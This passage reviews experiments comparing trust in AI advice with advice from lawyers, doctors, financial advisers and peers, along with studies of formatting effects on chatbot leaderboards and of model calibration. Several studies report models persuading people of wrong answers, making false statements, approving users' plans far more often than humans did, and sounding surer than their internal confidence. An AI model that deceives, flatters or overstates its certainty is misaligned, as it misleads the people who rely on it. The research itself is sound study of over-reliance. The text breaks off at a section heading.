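For *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues wrote 18 legal questions based on posts to a UK online legal advice forum. Three lawyers, who specialised in traffic, planning and property law, answered the questions in their own fields, and GPT-4o answered all 18. In the first experiment, 100 members of the public each read nine answers from lawyers and nine from the model. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer. Only half of them saw who had written the answers. A second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom saw who had written the answers.

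| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. The size of the effect implies that roughly seven in ten readers in the first experiment, and just under two thirds in the second, gave the model's advice a higher average rating. When the source was shown, the lawyers still did not come out ahead, but the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Knowing the source seems to have helped the lawyers more than the model, though the evidence for this is weak.

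Three of the model's 18 answers opened with a phrase such as "As a lawyer", which may have inflated its ratings. Readers in the earlier experiments who didn't know the source could have taken those answers for a lawyer's. The researchers removed these openings only for a third experiment, in which 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of text apart. Those participants did little better than guessing. Given one text of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time.

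The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, so the ratings can't show whether people were wrong to prefer the model's. In one case, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. The model advised the owner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the site has special protection. If the lawyer was right, an owner who followed the model's advice might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

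Schneiders and colleagues suggest that lawyers hedge because a mistake can lose them their reputation or licence, or lead to a negligence claim, while models often sound too sure. This would fit the idea that hedging made the lawyers less influential, but the researchers didn't measure how confident either set of texts sounded, and the examples they print are mixed. In one, a landlord had verbally promised a tenant that a dog was allowed, but the written contract banned pets. The model wrote that the promise "could constitute a waiver" if the tenant had evidence, and that the outcome would depend on the details. The lawyer called the tenant's position "a hard argument to make" and cited a court ruling that might defeat it. Both answers hedge, but the lawyer's gives the tenant more specific reasons to doubt the case.

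### Doctors against GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public. GPT-3, a much older and weaker model than GPT-4o, answered the same questions. Four physicians assessed the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The study had three experiments with about 100 people each. In the second, 96 people rated a mixture of the doctors' and the model's answers without knowing who had written them.

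| | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory, from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The model's more accurate answers did clearly better than the doctors' on the first three measures. Its less accurate answers did not differ significantly from the doctors'. The answers ranked in the same order on how likely people said they were to follow the advice, but those differences could be due to chance.

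The study's title says people trusted the model too much, which the results only partly support. The "low accuracy" group was broader than its name suggests. Physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in that group. They also knew they were assessing a machine. When six other physicians assessed the model's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Members of the public who rated the two about equally may therefore have been right, at least on average.

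More worryingly, the ratings fell little when the model's answers got worse. Trustworthiness dropped by only a fifth of a point between the high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups. A newer model would make fewer medical mistakes, so following its advice would do less harm, but the remaining mistakes would be no easier for a patient to spot.

A confident tone is also unlikely to explain GPT-3's good ratings, because in several of the printed examples the model hedged and the doctor did not. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor's reply began with "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. The model wrote that surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". Readers did say they understood the model's answers better (4.58 and 4.48 out of 5, against 3.97 for the doctors), and some of the doctors' replies were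 full of typing errors. The doctors were writing quick replies to strangers, which differ from the kind of assessment a specialist would send to a warehouse manager.

The third experiment labeled the answers at random. People trusted the model's high-accuracy answers more when the label attributed them to a doctor, but the label had no effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers. People may therefore have noticed some difference in quality after all.

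### Changing people's answers in conversation

Both of those studies asked people what they thought or would do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instead recorded whether people changed their answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

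The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants recruited online. Each adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The 263 people who received advice ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. These figures include questions on which the adviser supported what the participant already thought. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, the rates work out to about 71% for GPT-5 and 48% for people.

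| Adviser's position on the last question | Followed GPT-5 | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78% | 65% |
| Wrong | 63% | 33% |

The model's lead looks larger when it was arguing for a wrong answer, though this difference could be chance. Human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer after getting the question right themselves, succeeding 26% of the time. People may find it hard to argue well for something they don't believe, which would give their listeners some protection. Human advisers also openly gave up their assigned position in 6.4% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

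Beliefs about machines probably don't explain much of the gap. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a person thought their adviser was an AI too. Those who made this mistake were about as likely to be persuaded as those who correctly thought they had a human adviser (51% against 47%).

Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, so they could judge the adviser's record. On the last question, 90% followed a version of GPT-5 that had been right four times out of four, and 55% followed one that had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a perfect record made little difference. But these advisers knew no more than the people they were advising, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they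 defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A specialist who has been right for years and can explain the right answer might get more credit for a good record.

An earlier experiment, with 420 students and the older GPT-4.5, tested what happens when people never learn the correct answers. For the last question, the researchers chose one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the model persuaded 48% of participants when it had been wrong four times in a row and 38% when it had been right four times, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, it persuaded 21% of participants when it had been wrong and 67% when it had been right.

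The model's arguments made a large difference. Among people who received no feedback, fewer than one in five accepted the wrong answer when a one-line message asserted that it was correct without explaining why. Because that message was completely unhedged, the result suggests that confidence alone was not enough to persuade most of them.

The researchers told these models to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed them to make things up, which an ordinary assistant is not supposed to do. The results show that a fluent model can talk people out of correct answers they are sure of, but not how often this happens in normal use.

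*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when these experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Debaters are experts in persuasion rather than in the subject under discussion, so a specialist with private knowledge might do better or worse.

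### Trust and decisions about money

People can trust an adviser more without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The winner's decision was binding. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of adviser they had. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

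People rated the model 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If you picked at random one person who had talked to the model and one who had talked to a human adviser, the first would give the higher rating about 74% of the time. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

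This result doesn't rule out an effect of trust on reliance, because the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same thing. When advisers suggested a sum, the average was £36.70 from the model and £35.90 from people. A manager whose two sources agree will also do much the same thing whichever one they trust. The model also explicitly or implicitly approved of the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, against 47% for people, and someone who hears that their plan is fine has little reason to change it. The model seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to, since it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times when the researchers asked it directly how it would split the money.

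The fund experiment was a better test because each adviser had to promote one option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people decide how much to invest in each of six periods and then choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. For someone who invests *x* units per period, the final values are therefore in the ratio

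(*x* − 2) × 0.91 to (*x* − 6) × 0.97.

The two funds are equal when *x* is about 66.7. Whatever the market does, fund A is better below that value and fund B is better above it, so the right choice doesn't depend on personal taste. Even so, only 64% of people chose the better fund without advice.

A random draw decided whether the adviser promoted the better fund or the worse one. Human advisers earned an extra £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they promoted. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but 200 investors were paired with people who said they worked as financial advisers.

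| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% | 31 |
| Financial adviser | 82% | 38% | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 35% | 54 |

Here the model influenced what people did with their own money more than human advisers did, whether its advice was good or bad. The financial advisers closed more than half of the gap in influence between ordinary participants and the model. Whether they were less influential than the model is uncertain, because the group was small and neither of its two comparisons with the model was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Studies that use untrained advisers may therefore exaggerate how badly a real expert would do. But the financial advisers were acting as salespeople in this task, with a commission to earn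 and no reason to express doubt.

In one version of the experiment, investors learned that their bank provided the chatbot and might profit from their choice. This warning about a conflict of interest made no clear difference to how much they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with a neutral chatbot's.

In three experiments with real payments, Merkle (*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, 2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. According to Greubel and colleagues, people were more likely to follow ChatGPT.

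Trust ratings can overstate a model's influence, as the donations suggest, but they can also hide it. Investors who had talked to the neutral chatbot gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. They were nearly as satisfied with the worse advice, even though it had cut the share of correct choices by 29 points. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback followed a consistently wrong model 89% of the time and a consistently right one 90% of the time on a final question they were unsure about. Yet in a survey afterwards, they said the wrong model had made more mistakes. A manager may likewise follow a model's recommendation and still describe the model as unreliable.

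### Everything that differs between the texts

If people follow a model's advice more than a person's, it could be because the model is more accurate, writes more, sounds more certain, agrees with them more or replies faster. Each study controlled some of these factors but not others.

| | Law | Health | Reasoning questions | Donation | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Not checked | Checked for the model, partly for doctors | Researchers set which side was right | No right answer | Random draw set which side was right |
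| Length | Model 124 words, lawyers 170 | Similar, 40 to 47 words | Model's messages four times as long | Model 525 words, people 65 | Model's longer |
| Confidence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | People higher on one rough measure |
| Agreement with the user | Not measured | Not measured | Always disagreed on the last question | Model agreed more | Not measured |
| Speed | Hidden from readers | Hidden from readers | Similar gaps between messages | Model's conversations shorter | Not measured |

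The researchers assigned the conclusions in the reasoning questions and the fund experiment, so the model's lead there can't be due to having the right conclusion more often. Agreement can't explain its lead on the last reasoning question, where it always disagreed. Flattery is also a weak explanation. An adviser who opened with a compliment was more likely to succeed, but GPT-5 flattered people in only about 8% of conversations.

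Length could matter a lot in the live conversations, but it can't explain the result of the legal study, because the lawyers wrote more than the model. The model's sentences in that study were harder to read by a standard readability formula, and Schneiders and colleagues wonder whether people mistook complexity for quality.

The only measurement of confidence goes against the premise that people follow models because models sound surer. Greubel and colleagues used a program to score the advisers' messages by the words they contained. The human advisers scored higher than the model on confident, high-status language, which was associated with slightly more success, but the model still outperformed them. A word-based score is a crude measure of how sure a person sounds, and these advisers stood to earn a commission, which may have discouraged hedging. Still, the result shows that a model can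 outperform people who aren't hedging.

The model seems to have had better arguments, or at least arguments that seemed better. GPT-5 mini rated each transcript's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, with the adviser's identity hidden, and gave the model's advice an average of 6.2 and the humans' 4.7. When the researchers controlled for this score, the difference in success shrank from 12 percentage points to 2, but it was 6 points when they also controlled for features of the language. The score doesn't explain much, since advice rated as persuasive would be expected to persuade. GPT-5 mini was also rating its own advice, although Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results.

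### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests the warehouse manager's problem directly. The human advisers weren't calibrated experts stating honest probabilities, and the researchers never varied how confident the model or the human sounded while keeping the rest of the advice the same. Readers also never had to choose between advice from a model and advice from a human on the same question.

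Two other studies each come closer on one part of the comparison. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), 285 people read advice with the same facts, figures and recommendation, written in a neutral AI style, a structured expert style or an informal style typical of online communities. Some saw the true source, some saw a false one and some saw none. This design separates the effect of the writing from that of the label, but an expert style isn't the same as a calibrated hedge. In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (2025), Pal, Chua and Banerjee gave people conflicting investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. They studied how participants' attitudes and willingness to take risks affected which source participants intended to follow, not how sure each source sounded.

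No published experiment seems to cross an expert's calibrated hedging with a model's confidence and accuracy. Such an experiment would need questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants don't, such as whether certain border crossings closed in past years. Specialists would give a probability and their reasons for each question, without looking up the outcome, and a model would answer the same questions. Participants would then see both answers wherever the specialists and the model disagree.

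Each answer would come in a flat version and a version with an honest probability, with the same reasons, length and layout. That gives four pairings:

| | Model flat | Model hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert hedged** | The warehouse case | Tests both sources with honest doubt |
| **Expert flat** | Tests both sources without doubt | The warehouse case reversed |

If people favour the model's advice only when it is stated confidently and the expert's is hedged, the difference in tone causes the preference. If they favour it in all four pairings of confident and hedged advice, the cause is something else, such as the model's reasons or its label. Giving some participants the true labels, some no labels and some swapped labels would separate the effect of the reasons from that of the label.

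Accuracy is harder to vary than tone. A specialist who is right 65% of the time overall may be right less often when a good model disagrees. In the warehouse example, with independent evidence and a machine that is right 70% of the time, the specialist would be right in only about 44% of such disputes. The researchers would need one group of disputed questions on which the specialists were mostly right and another on which the model was mostly right, because otherwise a preference for the model could simply be good judgment.

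The experiments should measure decisions with money at stake rather than ratings. For example, participants could choose whether to spend $7.50 to avoid a possible loss of $10, which is a small version of the warehouse manager's choice. They should also report what probability they thought each answer expressed, so that researchers can distinguish misreading from distrust. The money participants lose by following the wrong source would then directly measure over-reliance.

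Collecting enough expert forecasts would be harder than finding participants. If everyone makes one decision, each pairing needs about 390 people, or roughly 1,560 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who follow the model. The study of debaters and canvassers had more than four times that total. Establishing that a group of specialists is right 65% of the time, give or take five points, takes about 350 forecasts. The three lawyers in the legal study had only 18 questions between them and often needed days or weeks to answer.

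## What length, layout and ease of reading contribute

The machine's report on the border crossing would probably also look different from the specialist's. It might run to a page, with headings, bullet points, a conclusion in bold and a few links, while the specialist sends one short paragraph full of qualifications. To find out whether this matters, researchers have to separate the form of a text from its content. Psychologists do this by showing people the same statement in different forms. The people who run chatbot leaderboards use statistics instead, because the answers they compare differ in both form and content.

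### Easy print and repeated claims

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or understand, and it can affect whether that thing seems true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), using short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". They showed each statement in a colour that was easy or hard to read against a white background, and asked people whether it was true. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level.

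The effect of easy-to-read print seems to depend on what people have just been reading. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found in *Discrepant fluency increases subjective truth* (2008) that easy print made a statement seem truer when it followed statements in harder print. If this carries over to whole documents, a cleanly laid out report would gain the most credibility when it is read next to an expert's dense paragraph.

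Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and the evidence for its effect is much stronger. In the usual experiment, people read a list of trivia statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes repeated and new statements. Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 such studies in *The Truth About the Truth* (2010) and found that repetition raised truth ratings by about 0.4 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr analysed ratings from 567 people, who gave new statements an average of 4.14 out of 7 and repeated ones 4.52. The effect shrank as the delay between reading and rating grew from minutes to a month. Readers may also find a machine's conclusion more believable when its report states it at the top, in the body and in a closing summary, although repeating a conclusion within one report isn't quite the same as repeating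 trivia.

Other fluency findings have not replicated. A well-known 2007 experiment suggested that a hard-to-read font helps people solve trick questions by making them think more carefully. In *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) reported that people believe trivia statements less when they hear them in a foreign accent, but Souza and Markman (2013) failed to reproduce this in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*.

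Ease of reading can't explain much of the difference in how decision-makers weigh flat and hedged claims, because "unlikely but possible" is about as easy to read as "will close". Model-written text also isn't always easier to read. In the legal study by Schneiders and colleagues, GPT-4o's sentences were harder to read than the lawyers', but people still preferred its advice.

### How leaderboards estimate the effect of style

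Public chatbot leaderboards get their data from people who type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The usual way to turn these votes into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style to the model behind Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these leaderboards:

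P(A beats B) = σ(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two chatbots. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, list items, headings or bold passages. Each γ is the weight on that feature that best fits the votes, and it is close to zero if the feature doesn't help predict which chatbot wins.

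LMSYS measures length in tokens, the words and word fragments that models produce. Twenty extra tokens barely lengthen a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. LMSYS therefore divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum, which gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. It then rescales the result so that one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers.

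Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, fitted the same kind of statistical model to two rounds of votes. Ten AI agents each trained a version of the same small language model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the versions blind. The agents then saw the votes and trained their versions further before a second round.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
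|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum of the four | 0.323 | 0.679 | 0.726 |
| Votes won in an otherwise even contest | 58% | 66% | 67% |

The last row shows what the weights imply for an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on all four features when the two chatbots are equally strong. The separate weights are not reliable. Bold text seemed to matter a lot in the first round and not at all in the second, and the first-round weight for length could be zero because it rests on only 795 votes. Longer answers usually have more lists and bold text, so the model can't easily separate the effects of the four features. The sums of the weights differ less between the two rounds than the separate weights do.

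*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows the same problem in a much larger analysis, covering about 137,000 votes on French-language answers from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. It uses plain rather than relative differences, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table. On its own, an extra standard deviation of bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% after accounting for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% after adding length and language. Length itself then went with 8% higher odds, and lists no longer had a clear effect. Ease of reading made almost no difference. Variety of vocabulary mattered more than any kind of formatting, at 17%, perhaps because answers with more specific content use more different words.

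Adjusting for style can greatly change a chatbot's rank. Accounting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th among 116 models, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When Zilinskas and colleagues also accounted for length and language, 36 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first. These jumps are large partly because many models have similar strengths, so a small change in score can move a model past dozens of others. Adding length and language to the formatting terms only raised the share of votes the statistical model could predict from 63.5% to 64.2%.

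### Longer answers may also be better answers

In raw comparisons, length appears to matter a great deal. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, the longer answer won 72% of the time. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which covers a leaderboard built into a chat application, found that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won only 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties made up part of the rest.

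A longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted. In the study by Huang and colleagues, one AI agent trained a model whose median answer was only 61 tokens long, and the model came last. After seeing the votes, the agent produced a version that typically wrote 508 tokens. The gap to the reference model shrank from 207 rating points to 35, so the expected share of votes against that model rose from about 23% to 45%. These ratings adjust for length and formatting, so the new version had probably improved in other ways, unless the adjustment misses part of the effect of length. Another agent cut its model's median answer from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with the reference.

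Zilinskas and colleagues compared their leaderboard rankings with seven sets of scores from tests that have right answers, and found that adjusting for style did not improve the agreement. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. Adjusting should have improved the agreement if style were only a distraction, so one possible explanation is that good models also write well-organised answers.

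Readers who know the subject seem to care less about length. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes from 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions and found a weight for length of 0.141, a little over half of Chatbot Arena's. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and measured how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An extra standard deviation of this unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points, while extra length had no detectable effect. These readers may have favoured longer answers mainly because they tended to contain more.

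Some evidence suggests that readers can value form over accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Brevity can be a flaw, but it is easier to see than a factual error, so a decision-maker may notice that the specialist's paragraph is short and miss an error in the machine's report.

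Scale AI also found that people preferred answers that took longer to load, even after accounting for length and formatting. The company suggests that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought. One might expect the opposite from the experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, in which quick answers made a machine seem surer. A slow answer could seem both less sure and more thorough. The slower models may also have been better in ways that Scale AI did not measure.

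### Links that readers rarely check

Citations that readers don't check are part of a text's form. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust in a randomised experiment with 303 people. Each person asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations led either to web pages that a search found for that answer or to pages picked at random from other people's questions.

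People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random ones less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People checked the citations with their mouse on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. They presumably read the source for even fewer, since hovering over a citation was enough to show its web address. People trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't, but this doesn't prove that checking lowers trust, since they may have checked answers they already doubted.

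Consistent with these results, users voting on chatbots that search the web rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 in the votes and irrelevant ones 0.27. By contrast, the researchers who voted in *SciArena* rewarded supporting citations (0.155) and penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones by almost the same amount.

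It is less clear whether experts want more citations. *SciArena* found a slight preference for answers with more citations. Hou and colleagues, who separated the number of citations from the variety of sources, found that researchers preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. An answer that cites the same paper eight times may look padded to someone who knows the field.

Style effects also differ enough between ordinary chat and web search that Chatbot Arena's operators changed their method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 they returned the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores while they studied the issue.

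Outside experiments, chatbots often appeal to authority without giving a link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbot's answer mentioned research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of them, but included a written web address in only 1.33%. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, a manager who reads "according to regional analysts" in the machine's report may have no link to check.

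The kind of supporting text a system shows with its answer can matter more than whether it offers a source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. About 30% of these supposed facts were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs and one had a model-written explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People who read the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but people who read the explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer of its errors. A short quotation from the border records would therefore probably help the manager more than a fluent explanation of why the machine's forecast is right.

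### How much of the machine's advantage this could explain

If the machine's report and the specialist's paragraph were equally good, but the report was one standard deviation ahead in length, lists, headings and bold text, the leaderboard weights imply that the report would win 58% to 67% of votes. Some of that lead comes from the useful content that longer answers contain, so the effect of form alone is probably smaller. But a single paragraph could be more than one standard deviation behind. Its length might also matter more because it is short. In the French data, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and only 6% higher odds among longer ones. A reasonable guess is that form alone would lead the machine's report to win 55% to 65% of the time against an equally good paragraph.

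Layout may matter more than usual for the manager's question. The link between bold text and winning was stronger for requests for advice, and for questions about politics, law and health, than for most others, though these differences are uncertain because the groups were smaller. The link was much weaker in conversations with follow-up questions, where bold text was associated with 3% higher odds of winning, compared with 16% in single exchanges. Perhaps people who question a chatbot learn enough about it to stop relying on its layout. But these people chose to keep talking, so they and their questions may have differed from the start.

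Even an effect at the top of that range would not fully explain the machine's lead in every experiment with separately written advice. For example, GPT-5 led human advisers by 23 points on a disputed reasoning question, which seems to be more than length, layout and ease of reading could produce alone.

Votes are also a poor guide to which advice people will rely on. A reader loses nothing by voting for the tidier of two chatbot answers, and because both come from machines, the vote doesn't show how the reader would treat an expert. The manager has a lot of money at stake and so has good reason to look past the headings. Layout will probably matter most if the manager is too busy to read both reports in full and skims for a conclusion, which is easier to find in bold at the top of the page.

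## How sure language models sound and how often they are right

The machine's report states flatly that the crossing will close. The manager can't tell from that sentence whether the same model would have predicted an open border if asked again a minute later. The flat tone would be a useful guide if models used it only when they were very likely to be right. Researchers have tested whether they do, and the results depend a good deal on which kind of confidence is measured.

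### Internal, reported and conveyed confidence

A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next word and choosing one of the likelier ones. These probabilities measure the model's internal confidence, or how strongly it favours one answer over others. Companies often don't release them, so researchers also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten versions of the border report predict a closure, the model's internal confidence in closure is about 90%, however each one is worded.

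Reported confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this figure like any other text, so it needn't match the model's internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two in 30 models and found that, on average, they were only weakly related across answers. Models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, often reported higher confidence and were worse calibrated.

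The manager normally sees neither figure, only how certain the prose sounds. To measure that, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid online workers to score thousands of sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded. They then trained a small program to predict the scores. It was typically off by about 7 points, while GPT-5 was off by 14 to 17. The researchers had kept only about a quarter of the workers' scores, dropping those far from the average, so real readers would differ from the program by more than 7 points.

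These three kinds of confidence can easily differ. A model might predict closure in six of ten attempts, report 85% confidence when asked, and write "will close".

Whether a language model sounds surer than it is may depend on how its internal confidence is estimated. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated internal confidence in several ways for the same passages of text. An estimate based on word probabilities had a correlation of 0.63 with how decisive the wording was, compared with only 0.10 for an estimate based on repeated sampling.

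### Calibration error and faithful wording

The usual measure of calibration for models is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |share right in group *m* − average confidence in group *m*|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at two levels of confidence.

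| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 0.25 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 0.05 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The calibration error is 0.17. If the model had put 64% confidence on every answer, the error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, just as forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning does not help anyone tell which days will be wet.

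Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with a score called AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help to pick out the errors, and 1 means every right answer came with more confidence than every wrong one. The model in the table scores 0.58.

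When a model is poor at discriminating between its right and wrong answers, withholding the ones that might be wrong also withholds many that are right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that discrimination scores on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that had a score of 0.71 and got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

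Yona and colleagues suggest that models should hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them. They call this faithful uncertainty, meaning wording that matches the model's internal confidence. The score for one claim is

faithfulness = 1 − |certainty conveyed − internal confidence|

If a model predicts closure in seven attempts out of ten but writes "will close", which sounds 95% certain, it scores 0.75. It would score 1 if it wrote "probably" and readers took that to mean 70%. To score a whole model, researchers average across different levels of internal confidence, so a model can't do well just by answering easy questions without hedging. An average of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to internal confidence.

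A model's wording can faithfully reflect its confidence and still be wrong. If the model predicts closure ten times out of ten, "will close" is faithful wording even if the border stays open. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them. The manager therefore needs the model to be calibrated as well as faithful.

### From rare hedges to hedges on request

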